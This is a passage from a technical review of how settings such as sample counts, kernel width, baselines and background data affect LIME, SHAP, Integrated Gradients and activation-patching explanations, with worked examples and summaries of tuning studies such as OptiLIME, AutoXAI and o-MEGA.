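LIME or KernelSHAP may need more samples for one model than for another, even when both models are equally good at the same task. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) tested this on four datasets in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tables (Dry Bean, Breast Cancer and Ionosphere) and 20 networks on AG News, a collection of news texts. Within a dataset, the networks differed only in their random initial weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best, which left between 20 and 100 per dataset.

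They used the Captum library to explain each held-out input ten times at each of five sample counts, and measured the average Euclidean distance between the ten explanations. They considered a model converged at the smallest sample count for which the next larger count does not halve this distance. Captum's defaults are 25 samples for KernelSHAP and 50 for LIME.

| Dataset | Features | Models | KernelSHAP converged at 25 | LIME converged at 50 | All converged by (KernelSHAP; LIME) |
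|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | about 43 words | 20 | 0 | 1 | 150; 300 |
| Dry Bean | 16 | 99 | 0 | 96 | 75; 75 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 100 | 0 | 65 | 100; 100 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 51 | 0 | 34 | 100; 125 |

LIME's default was enough for nearly every model on Dry Bean, about two-thirds of the models on Breast Cancer and Ionosphere, and almost none on AG News. KernelSHAP's default was not enough for any model. At 25 samples, the average distance between two KernelSHAP explanations of the same prediction was about 65,000 on AG News, 83,000 on Breast Cancer and 102,000 on Ionosphere, although the networks' outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1. On Dry Bean it was 0.61. The distances on the other three datasets were probably so large because the regression had more unknowns than observations, since only Dry Bean has clearly fewer than 25 features. With 50 samples, the distance on Breast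 Cancer fell to 0.45.

The convergence counts deserve some caution because they are hard to reconcile with the stated criterion. On AG News, the average distance for LIME fell from 0.047 at 25 samples to 0.033 at 50. This drop is much less than a factor of two, so a typical model should have counted as converged at 25 samples, yet the paper reports that only one model had converged by 50. A factor of two is also an odd threshold, because halving sampling noise takes four times as many samples.

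The distances are easier to interpret. On Dry Bean, where 96 of 99 models had converged at LIME's default, the distance was 0.096 at 50 samples and 0.052 at 125. Even there, using two and a half times as many samples would have nearly halved the noise in a user's explanations. "Converged" in this experiment means that further samples bring smaller gains, and the remaining noise may still be large enough to matter.

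Müller and colleagues conclude that users need to tune these settings for each model, and that sensible defaults are hard to choose. They have strong evidence that Captum's defaults are insufficient, but weaker evidence that each model needs its own tuning. For KernelSHAP and LIME, most models on a given dataset converged at one of two neighbouring sample counts, and 300 samples would have met the criterion for every model on all four datasets. Müller and colleagues themselves used 300 for both methods in the rest of the paper. They mention very large defaults as an option, but object that these would make the software less convenient. That objection doesn't seem very serious for a small network that runs in a fraction of a millisecond, though it could be decisive for a large, slow model.

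### Repeatable explanations without more samples

Another way to remove sampling noise is to choose the subsets without sampling. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) looked at how SHAP's own KernelSHAP picks its subsets. They sort the subsets into layers, where layer 1 contains every subset with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 every subset with two present or two absent, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 subsets, KernelSHAP evaluates all 30 subsets in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2. It then draws the remaining 960 at random from layers 3 to 7, so these differ from run to run.

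The effect on users can be substantial when the budget is small. With a budget of 200 subsets on Dry Bean, they asked for the four most important features and repeated the run 20 times on the same input. The number of features that appeared in every run, divided by the number that appeared in any run, was 0.74. (A budget of 200 is about a tenth of SHAP's default for a table with 16 features, so this is not a measurement of the default.)

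Their alternative fills one layer after another and samples only in the last. In the example with 15 features, it would evaluate all 910 subsets in layer 3 and draw just 50 from layer 4. If the budget ends exactly where a layer ends, nothing is random and every run gives the same explanation. The cheapest such budget covers only layer 1, with two subsets per feature. For this case they derive a formula. With $N$ for the set of all $M$ features, the attribution of feature $j$ is

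$$\phi_j = \tilde\phi_j + \frac{1}{M}\Bigl(f(N) - f(\emptyset) - \sum_i \tilde\phi_i\Bigr), \qquad \tilde\phi_j = \frac{f(\{j\}) - f(\emptyset) + f(N) - f(N \setminus \{j\})}{2}$$

For each feature, the algorithm averages the effect of adding it when no other features are present and the effect of removing it when all features are present. It then spreads the difference between the sum of these averages and the correct total equally over all features.

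These values can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong. Suppose a model has four features and outputs 1 if the first three are all present and 0 otherwise. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 for each of the first three features and 0 for the fourth, which the model does not use. With layer 1 alone, $\tilde\phi$ is 0.5 for each of the first three and 0 for the fourth, a total of 1.5. The correct total is 1, so the algorithm subtracts 0.125 from each of the four values. Every run therefore gives 0.375 for each of the first three features and −0.125 for the fourth.

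Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer 1 with exact SHAP values on five datasets, using the coefficient of determination, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than giving every feature the same attribution. On the Boston housing data, the average was 0.98 or 0.99 for all three types of model. It was −0.07 for a support vector machine on Dry Bean and 0.02 for a random forest on credit card data. The medians were higher, at 0.51 and 0.21, so a minority of very bad cases pulled the averages down. The rankings of features agreed better than the values did. Still, this method would get a perfect score on a stability test even in the cases where its attributions are furthest from the exact SHAP values. Using more samples reduces both the error and the variation between runs, while fixing which subsets the algorithm uses removes only the variation.

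### The size of the background data

The rows that the user draws as background data are a second source of randomness in SHAP. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined this in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* for DeepExplainer, SHAP's algorithm for neural networks. SHAP's documentation suggests 100 randomly drawn rows, but they found that other researchers used different numbers. Using data from 44,918 hospital admissions, they trained a small network to predict death in intensive care. They then drew 100 background samples of each size from 100 to 1,000 rows, and used each sample to explain the predictions for 13,476 admissions.

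The attributions varied much less with larger samples. For age, the variance summed over all admissions fell from 153 at 100 rows to 11 at 1,000 rows. For sodium it fell from 60 to 2.7, and for heart rate from 27 to 5.2. Variance from random sampling error should fall tenfold with ten times as many rows, and most of the 21 variables were not far from that. Averaged over the 13,476 admissions, the variance for age corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.11 per admission at 100 rows and 0.03 at 1,000. Since the model predicts a probability, 0.11 is a large uncertainty for a single patient.

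They also ranked the variables by importance across all admissions, split each ranking into quarters, and compared the quarters across background samples. Agreement on which variables fell in each quarter was 0.87 at 100 rows and 0.92 at 1,000, where 1 is full agreement. A second measure, adapted from a score for machine translation, was based on whether the same variables stood next to each other in the same order. It was 0.43 at 100 rows and only 0.64 at 1,000. Both measures were lowest in the second quarter of the ranking, so the most and least important variables were ranked more reliably than those in between. They advise using as many background rows as computing resources allow, since the computation needed rises in proportion to the number of rows.

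Two later papers seem to contradict this. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that global SHAP rankings were already stable at small samples, using random forests on seven regression datasets. But it varied the number of rows whose predictions it explained, from 50 to about 600, not the background data. The result shows that a user can estimate which features matter overall without explaining thousands of predictions, but not how many background rows each explanation needs.

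*Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute made from slag, compared KernelSHAP with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background rows and found very similar importances and rankings. These importances were averages of absolute attributions over a test set, averaged again over ten random splits of the data. As with LIME's seed, such averages can agree closely even when the attributions for one prediction depend on which rows the user drew. The finding is therefore compatible with the one from intensive care, where the problem was greatest for individual attributions and for the exact order of the middle variables. Yuan and colleagues used one dataset and one network, and many models may well need fewer rows than theirs did.

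All three results concern noise that larger samples remove, and not the choice of the population from which the rows come.

### Near-ties in rankings

Users often look only at the top few features, and a tiny change in the attributions can change that list. If two features have attributions of 0.101 and 0.100 in one run and 0.100 and 0.101 in the next, the distance between the explanations is negligible but the order has reversed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated runs of KernelSHAP with randomly drawn background data on four datasets, including German Credit and ACS Income. It used Euclidean distance, the overlap of the top three features and a measure of agreement between rankings, and found that Euclidean distance could understate how unstable the rankings were. The experiment doesn't separate the noise from sampling subsets from the noise from sampling background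 rows, so users can't learn from it which kind of sampling needs more computation.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose to report how much of a ranking a user can trust. They run a method many times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. Then they count how far down the ranking the distributions remain clearly separate. If two attributions have normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, their measure of separation is

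$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0 for identical distributions and approaches 1 as the gap grows. They require at least 0.9, which means a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations.

Conti and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tables, with the same sample count and background data for both methods. For a random forest, SHAP's trustworthy ranking was at least as long as LIME's for every input on two of the tables, for 96 per cent of inputs on the third and for 74 per cent on the fourth. On the first two, SHAP's attributions were practically identical in every run, which they explain by the large sample size. The comparison therefore holds for one sample count and might differ at another. They point out that high enough sampling settings would remove the variation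 altogether. They also warn that a completely unfaithful method can reach the maximum of their measure.

With their threshold, separating two nearly tied features can take many more samples. If the features are one standard deviation apart at the default sample count, the user needs about seven times as many samples, and if they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, about 700 times as many. When it would take that many, it would usually be more sensible to report the two features as tied.

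## Which settings change the question an explanation answers?

The best value for some settings, such as LIME's kernel width and SHAP's background data, depends on what the user wants to know, because different values give correct answers to different questions about the model.

### Kernel width

Suppose that a bank gives loan applicants 3 points for proof of income and 1 point for a guarantor. A payslip and a tax return both count as proof of income, but handing in both earns nothing extra. If 1 stands for a document that the applicant hands in and 0 for a missing one, the score is

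$$f(x) = 3\max(x_1, x_2) + x_3$$

where $x_1$ is the payslip, $x_2$ the tax return and $x_3$ the guarantor's letter. An applicant hands in all three, scores 4, and wants to know which documents mattered.

One way to find out is to remove each document alone. Without the payslip the score is still 4, and the same goes for the tax return. Without the guarantor's letter it falls to 3. This method, leave-one-out, gives attributions of (0, 0, 1). The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, instead averages what a feature adds over all subsets $S$ of the other features:

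$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The payslip adds 3 points to each of the two subsets without the tax return and nothing to the two subsets with it, so its average is 1.5. The Banzhaf values are (1.5, 1.5, 1). The guarantor's letter is the most important document by the first method and the least important by the second, and both rankings are correct. An applicant who wants to know which document they could have left at home needs the first answer, while the second is more useful to someone who wants to know what the bank rewards in general.

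LIME can approach either the Banzhaf value or leave-one-out, depending on its kernel width. Lin and colleagues treat LIME as a regression over subsets of features, with an intercept and no penalty on the fitted weights. As the width grows, the subsets count more equally, and when they count exactly equally, the regression gives the exact Banzhaf value. As the width shrinks towards zero, subsets with two or more missing features lose nearly all their influence, and LIME approaches leave-one-out. Lin and colleagues argue for this second limit and confirm it numerically but do not prove it.

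With Euclidean distance, we can solve the bank example exactly. A copy with $m$ missing documents lies at distance $\sqrt{m}$, so at width $\kappa$ each missing document multiplies the copy's weight by $r = \exp(-1/2\kappa^2)$. If the software evaluates every subset once, the fitted weight of the payslip is its weighted average contribution. It contributes 3 points when the tax return is missing, which accounts for a share $r/(1+r)$ of the total weight, and nothing otherwise. The attributions are therefore

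$$a_1 = a_2 = \frac{3r}{1+r}, \qquad a_3 = 1$$

| Kernel width | Payslip | Tax return | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1 |
| very large | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The ranking reverses at a width of about 0.85. LIME's rule for tabular data would set the width to 1.30 for three features, and at that width the guarantor ranks last.

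For inputs with 10 to 25 features, Lin and colleagues found almost no difference between LIME at its default widths and the Banzhaf value. For images, they divide the squared distance by 0.25, while the LIME package divides it by 0.125, but this hardly matters for an image with 50 superpixels. With the package's kernel, the weighted average copy has about 26 visible superpixels, compared with 25 without weighting. So for images, LIME at its defaults describes what a region adds when roughly half of the picture is grey. For tables, the division into quartiles makes the alterations even more drastic.

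Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments. They report that LIME's default settings tend to emphasise a feature's average behaviour, and that users often have to tune LIME to detect effects that depend on other features. In one simulation, the correct output is 1 if two features $v_1$ and $v_2$ both exceed −1/3, and 0 otherwise. Each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. When $v_2$ is below −1/3, changing $v_1$ makes no difference. LIME nevertheless gave $v_1$ about the same importance whatever the value of $v_2$. (They had raised LIME's number of bins to 10, so this was not quite a test of the defaults.)

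SHAP also gives $v_1$ some credit in that region. Suppose a model has learned the rule perfectly and a row has a high $v_1$ and a low $v_2$. The average output is 4/9, knowing $v_1$ raises it to 2/3, and knowing $v_2$ lowers it to 0 whether or not $v_1$ is known. The Shapley value of $v_1$ is therefore half the rise from 4/9 to 2/3, or 1/9. This is correct as an average over what else one might know about the row, but it would mislead a user who wanted to know whether changing $v_1$ could change this prediction. Bladen and colleagues, who propose a competing method that gives zero in such cases, say that the non-zero values are not inherently a flaw in LIME or SHAP, and that tuning LIME is difficult because users rarely know the true interactions. Even a user who knew them would have to choose between the local effect and the average one.

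### Baselines

The baseline determines what a method compares the input with. Suppose a hospital computes a risk score from blood sugar $g$, in millimoles per litre, and age $a$:

$$f = 10 - 2g + 0.1a$$

For a linear model, Integrated Gradients gives each feature its coefficient times its distance from the baseline. For a patient aged 50 whose blood sugar is 0, the score is 15.

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Blood sugar | Age |
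|---|---|---|---|
| all zeros | 10 | 0 | +5 |
| average patient ($g = 5$, $a = 60$) | 6 | +10 | −1 |

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses the same imaginary patient, without the numbers, to criticise the common all-zero baseline. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, yet the method attributes none of the high risk to it, because it equals its baseline value. The arithmetic in the first row is correct, but it compares the patient with a newborn who has no blood sugar, which is a comparison probably nobody wants. So a baseline can be a poor choice even where no single baseline is best. The effect of this default also depends on how the developer prepared the data, because if they first standardised both features, so that 0 stood for the average value, it would give the second row.

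For images, the article considers several replacements for a black baseline, and each has a drawback. The valid image furthest from the original differs from it at every pixel, but it carries a great deal of information about the original, so it hardly represents missing information. A blurred copy favours fine detail, since a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes. A random image may happen to match the original at some pixels, which then get almost no credit. Averaging the attributions over many baselines from a distribution $D$ removes these accidents:

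$$\phi_i(x) = \mathrm{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\bigr]$$

The user then has to choose $D$ instead of a single baseline, and the article concedes that this may only postpone the problem.

It also compares the candidate baselines with a deletion test on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replacing pixels with either an average value or a blurred version. Uniform random images and samples of training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring. Such a test may therefore favour a baseline that resembles whatever replaces the removed pixels.

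Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a comparable experiment on five tables with 11 to 561 features. They used KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and two other methods, masked the top-ranked features with random noise, and measured the loss of accuracy. No baseline was best in every case. Averages of training rows, noisy copies of the input, blurred rows and constants usually did well. Uniform random rows, which had done well on photographs, often struggled to beat a random control, although the test itself used noise to remove features. Haug and colleagues suspect that drawing uniformly across very different columns produces rows unlike any real data. They had standardised their continuous features, so a constant of zero is the average for those features. That may be why constants did about as well as training averages, so the result doesn't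 support using zeros with unstandardised data.

Such experiments can show that a baseline leads to a poor ranking of features on a particular test, but not whether a doctor should compare a patient with the average patient or with a healthy one.

Researchers in climate science have argued that this dependence is useful. In *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a network learned to predict global mean temperature from maps of annual temperature in climate simulations. Changing the baseline altered the size of the attributions and their pattern on the map. The paper recommends using different baselines to study different scientific questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes a similar point with the Lorenz-63 system, a simple set of equations whose solutions circle around two lobes. Integrated Gradients treated the two lobes roughly symmetrically when the baseline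 was the average state, but a different baseline changed the attributions. The paper concludes that "neither picture is wrong", because the network and the method are the same in both.

Other researchers think that a task can have a best baseline. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) say in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that a baseline should by definition lie on the model's decision boundary, where two classes score equally, and they propose a way to search for one there. *Carefully choose the baseline* partly agrees, since it considers a single uninformative baseline sufficient for classification. A baseline on the boundary makes sense for someone who wants to know why the model chose one class over another. But a boundary usually contains many points. If a model approves an input when $x_1 + x_2 - 4$ is positive, the input (3, 3) has an output of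 2. The points (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) are all on the boundary, and as baselines they give attributions of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Taking the nearest boundary point would select (2, 2), but that rule would need to be justified too.

### Comparison groups

A SHAP user makes the same kind of choice when selecting the background data. Suppose that another bank's score is half of the applicant's income minus their debts, both in thousands, and that it approves applicants who score at least 15. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10 scores 10, so the bank refuses the loan. The attributions depend on the group with which SHAP compares this applicant:

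| Background data | Average income | Average debts | Average score | Attribution of income | Attribution of debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 30 | 14 | 1 | +5 | +4 |
| approved applicants | 60 | 8 | 22 | −10 | −2 |
| approved applicants with a similar income | 42 | 3 | 18 | −1 | −7 |

Compared with all applicants, the refused applicant has a high income and low debts, so both features count in their favour and neither explains the refusal. Compared with approved applicants, the main problem is their lower income. Compared with approved applicants who earn about as much, the main problem is their higher debts, which may be the most useful thing to tell them if they can pay some off.

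A random sample of the training data, which many users would supply without much thought, corresponds to the first row.

### Corrupted prompts in language models

Researchers who study the insides of language models face a similar choice when they use activation patching, a method for finding which parts of a model contribute to an answer. It takes three runs. First, the researcher gives the model a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its internal activations. Then they run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, they use the corrupted prompt again but replace the activation of one component with the saved one. If the answer returns to "Paris", that component probably carries relevant information. A common score uses the logit difference LD, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome":

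$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The score is 1 if the patch fully restores the original preference and 0 if it has no effect. The corrupted prompt serves as a baseline because it defines what the model's state would be without the information.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. One adds strong random noise to the internal representation of the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones, as in the Colosseum example. They tested both on 145 pairs of factual prompts, patching five neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL (2019). With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which would suggest that the model retrieves the fact there. With swapped words, the peak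 almost disappeared. When they varied the number of patched layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words rather than adding noise whenever possible, because noise can push the model into states that never occurred in training, so that its components stop working normally. They tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". Components called name movers normally direct most of their attention to the correct name (0.58 on average), but with noise they split it between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). When Zhang and Nanda restored an earlier group of components on which the name movers depend, the logit difference recovered completely with swapped words (1.04) but only about halfway with noise (0.49). They don't claim that the results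 obtained with noise are illusory.

The choice of which words to corrupt more clearly changes the question. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", patching missed most of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary", nearly every variant of the technique found all three. They interpret this to mean that each corruption traces different information. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps the same two names in the sentence but changes which is the right answer. Changing the names themselves shows where the model processes them. A single default would be misleading here, and they recommend trying several choices.

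Patching also limits which corruptions a researcher can use. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how language models recover from damaged prompts, including those with missing words or added distractions. Removing words or adding distractions changes the length of the text, so positions in the clean and corrupted prompts no longer line up. The paper therefore restricts patching to replaced words and spelling errors, and excludes examples where even these change the length. Its patching results can help explain how a model recovers from a misspelt word but not from a missing one.

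### Consequences for defaults and tuning

A default for one of these settings determines which question the explanation answers, and the user usually isn't told. If the applicant runs LIME at its default width to find out which document they could have omitted, the guarantor's letter will appear to matter least, even though they needed only that letter and one proof of income. A benchmark that runs LIME at its defaults evaluates it on its maintainers' question, which may differ from the question a competing method's maintainers had in mind.

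Tuning the kernel width for stability can also change the question. For 10 features, if the model's outputs over all subsets change by a total distance of 1, Lin and colleagues' results imply that the attributions can change by at most 0.06 for the Banzhaf value, 0.45 for the Shapley value and 3.3 for leave-one-out. They show that the Banzhaf value has the lowest such limit, and leave-one-out the highest, among all methods that treat features symmetrically and keep each attribution within the range of the feature's actual contributions. The limit is the same for all three if the change in outputs is measured instead by the largest change in any single output. Procedures that choose the kernel width for stability, such as OptiLIME, will therefore tend to favour wide kernels, even when the user's question needs a narrow one.

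Scores for faithfulness can have the same effect. In the first bank's example, a wide kernel ranks the payslip and the tax return above the guarantor's letter, while a narrow kernel puts the letter first. The deletion test removes documents in that order:

| Ranking from | Score after 1 removal | After 2 | After 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wide kernel | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| narrow kernel | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

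Lower scores are better in this test. A tester who averages over all three removals will prefer the wide kernel, and one who stops after the first will prefer the narrow kernel. The tuned width therefore depends on when the tester decides to stop, and neither result is evidence that the other kernel describes the model less accurately.

The task often narrows the question down, so these settings need not be arbitrary. A refused applicant usually wants to know what distinguishes them from people whom the bank approved, which rules out using all applicants as background data. Someone who wants to know whether one document was necessary can remove it and rerun the model, without using LIME. A researcher looking for where a language model processes names has a reason to corrupt the names. The person who sets up the explanation can then choose a value for a stated reason and record it with the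 result. *Carefully choose the baseline* recommends this in every application. Package maintainers could do the same for their defaults, for example by documenting that a baseline of zeros represents the average row only if the data are standardised.

The task doesn't always determine every setting, though. A bank explaining why it refused an applicant could compare them with all approved applicants or only with those on a similar income. Switching from the first comparison to the second changes the main reason from income to debts. The bank can defend either comparison, provided it tells the applicant which one it used.

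## What tuning procedures exist, and how much do they improve on defaults?

To tune an explanation method, researchers choose a score and search for the settings that do best on it. They have done this for single predictions, whole datasets and particular networks. The improvement over defaults is harder to determine because most of them published scores only for the tuned settings.

### Tuning each explanation separately

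LIME's kernel width is an obvious setting to tune, since its default rule does not depend on the model. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) varied the width and measured local fit and stability. Local fit, or $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that LIME's linear model reproduces, counting nearby samples more. To measure stability, they ran LIME repeatedly on the same input and tested whether the fitted weights agreed.

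A narrow kernel improves the fit, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. It also makes the weights less stable, because closely bunched samples determine a slope poorly. Visani and colleagues tested this by fitting a polynomial to 20 points from the curve $x \sin x + 10$ and treating the polynomial as the model to explain. At all 20 points, the fit got worse and the weights became more stable as the kernel widened, apart from some noise.

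The user of OptiLIME sets a required fit $\tilde R^2$, and the algorithm looks for the widest kernel that reaches it, since that should give the most stable explanation. It does this by maximising

$$l(\kappa) = \tilde R^2 - \bigl|R^2(\kappa) - \tilde R^2\bigr|$$

which peaks where the fit equals the required value. The search method is Bayesian optimisation. It measures the fit at some random widths, estimates how fit depends on width, and uses the estimate to decide which width to try next. With 10 random widths and 30 further ones, a laptop needed a little over two minutes per explanation.

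We can work out what such a search would gain for the earlier pair of models, $\sin(x_1)$ and $\sin(5x_1)$, each with four standardised features. For a model $\sin(\omega x_1)$ at a row of zeros, with many samples drawn around the row, the fit is

$$R^2 = \frac{u}{\sinh u}, \qquad u = \omega^2 s^2$$

where $s^2$ is again the variance of the samples after weighting.

| Model | True slope | Fit at default width 1.5 | Weight of $x_1$ | Width for a fit of 0.9 | Weight of $x_1$ |
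|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin(x_1)$ | 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| $\sin(5x_1)$ | 5 | almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 3.3 |

For the first model, the default already fits better than required, so the search widens the kernel slightly to improve stability. For the second model, the search makes the kernel about eight times narrower, and $x_1$ no longer looks irrelevant.

These figures assume that LIME's regression has no penalty on large weights, but by default it has a ridge penalty of strength 1. Visani and colleagues argue that the penalty does only harm, because ridge regression helps with noisy data and LIME's samples are exact outputs of the model. With the default 5,000 samples, the penalty changes the weights in the example above by less than 0.1 per cent at a width of 1.5. At a width of 0.18, the samples have so little total weight that the penalty dominates and cuts the weight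 of $x_1$ in the second model from 3.3 to about 0.5. Anyone who tunes the width therefore has to remove the penalty or greatly increase the sample count.

Visani and colleagues also tested OptiLIME on a model that predicts the risk of death over twenty years, trained on health data from 14,407 people. They explained the predictions for two people, with a required fit of 0.9. An extra year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. The search chose a slightly wider kernel for the older person, so the two numbers describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers didn't run either explanation at LIME's default width, so we can't tell from this experiment whether tuning improved on the default.

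A fit of 0.95 at a narrow kernel width isn't necessarily better than one of 0.85 at a wide width, because the two refer to different sets of samples and a high fit is easier to reach at a narrow width. The required fit is therefore better understood as a definition of "local" that adapts to the model than as a measure of quality. S-LIME instead makes LIME more stable by drawing more samples, without changing the width.

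### Weighing several criteria

Some tools choose the explanation method as well as its settings. In Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, the tool is AutoXAI. The user picks $c$ criteria and gives each one a weight $w_q$. AutoXAI then looks for the settings $h$ that maximise

$$A(h) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{q=1}^{c} w_q\, s_q(h)$$

where $s_q$ is the score on criterion $q$, rescaled so that no criterion dominates merely because of its units.

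Cugny and colleagues tried this on neural networks for two tabular medical datasets, Diabetes (10 features) and Pima Indians (8 features), with LIME and KernelSHAP as the candidate methods. They again used Bayesian optimisation, with 25 rounds, to search over the number of features in the explanation, the number of samples and, for KernelSHAP, the rule for selecting features. They scored the explanations on stability under small changes to the input (weight 1), agreement with the model's response to noise (weight 2) and brevity (weight 0.5).

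The table shows some of the results for Diabetes. The last column, recalculated from the published scores, applies to a user who doesn't care about brevity.

| Method | Features in explanation | Published score | Score with no weight on brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| LIME | 3 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| LIME | 5 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| KernelSHAP | 1 | −0.29 | −0.51 |
| KernelSHAP | 3 | −0.63 | −0.76 |
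| KernelSHAP | 5 | −0.64 | −0.66 |

With the published weights, the best explanation has only one feature. Removing the weight on brevity reverses the order of the three LIME configurations, but LIME beats KernelSHAP on this dataset with or without that weight. On Pima Indians, the better method depends on how many features the user wants in the explanation. LIME scored higher with one feature (1.41 against 1.28) and with three (0.36 against 0.18), but KernelSHAP scored higher with five (0.07 against −0.19).

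There were so few features that all six KernelSHAP configurations in the published rankings had budgets large enough to cover every subset, so searching over budgets in that range couldn't improve the results.

AutoXAI first runs each method at its defaults to set the scale for the scores. Cugny and colleagues don't report how far the tuned settings improved on those defaults. They give raw scores for LIME at its defaults in a separate test of computing time, but they give the tuned scores only in rescaled form, so a reader can't subtract one from the other. In the computing-time test, measuring stability for one configuration took 488 seconds. Stopping early and reusing earlier results cut this to 1.2 seconds and changed the score by about 4 per cent.

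In *o-MEGA*, Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to text and to 11 methods, nine of them from Captum. Their model matches social media posts with claims that fact-checkers have already reviewed. Human annotators marked the words that justified each match, which left 512 usable pairs of posts and claims. They maximised the average of faithfulness, measured by removing words, and plausibility, measured by overlap with the words the annotators marked.

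The search used Optuna, a general tuning library. Its main algorithm was the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which uses the results of earlier trials to focus on more promising settings. The estimator took 14 trials and 0.38 hours to find the same best method as an exhaustive search, which took 35 trials and 1.1 hours.

An exhaustive search took only 35 trials because the tool's search space had very few values, mostly two per setting. For LIME, these included 80 and 90 samples and kernel widths of 450 and 750. Going from 80 to 90 samples reduces sampling noise by only about 6 per cent. One of the two distance measures was cosine distance, which can't exceed 2. With that measure and LIME's usual kernel, every sample has a weight of at least 0.99999 at either width, so the choice of width makes no practical difference. LIME came fifth, but a search this narrow is weak evidence of how well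 it could do.

| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window over tokens | 0.963 | 0.675 | 0.819 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.967 | 0.627 | 0.797 |
| Plain gradient | 0.966 | 0.621 | 0.794 |
| LIME | 0.962 | 0.599 | 0.781 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.952 | 0.563 | 0.757 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.927 | 0.354 | 0.641 |

All 11 methods scored between 0.927 and 0.967 for faithfulness, so plausibility decided most of the ranking. Gradient SHAP would have ranked first on faithfulness alone. Plausibility has the same weakness as localisation. If the model had matched a post for a bad reason, tuning for plausibility would move away from an accurate explanation.

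The order of the top methods is also uncertain. When Kriš and colleagues compared search algorithms, an exhaustive search for the best combined score selected the plain gradient, with 0.784. Another exhaustive search, which treated the two criteria separately, selected the sliding window, whose scores average 0.80. Under the same conditions, the first search should have selected the sliding window too, so either something else differed between the runs or the scores vary by about as much as the gaps between the leading methods. The paper recommends tuning over relying on the defaults, but doesn't report a run at the defaults.

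### Tuning for a particular network

The best explanation settings for an image classifier can depend on its training. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared nine explanation methods on 12 classifiers: five standard networks, five robust versions of the same architectures, and two trained on both ordinary and adversarial images. They suspected that the usual defaults suited standard networks, since researchers had tuned them on such networks.

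The tuning covered four methods that work by altering the image: LIME, Meaningful Perturbation, RISE and Extremal Perturbation. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the classifier confident. Extremal Perturbation searches for the most important regions of several fixed sizes. For each pair of method and network, a grid search tried every combination of the listed values on 250 ImageNet photographs. The last three columns count the networks whose best setting differed from the default.

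| Method and setting | Default | Search space | Standard (of 5) | Robust (of 5) | Mixed (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation, steps | 500 | 9 values, 5 to 500 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| RISE, masks and mask size | 8,000 and 7 | 105 combinations | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| LIME, superpixels | 50 | 6 values, 10 to 60 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Extremal Perturbation, region sizes | 4 sizes, 2.5% to 20% | 8 lists | 1 | 1 | 0 |

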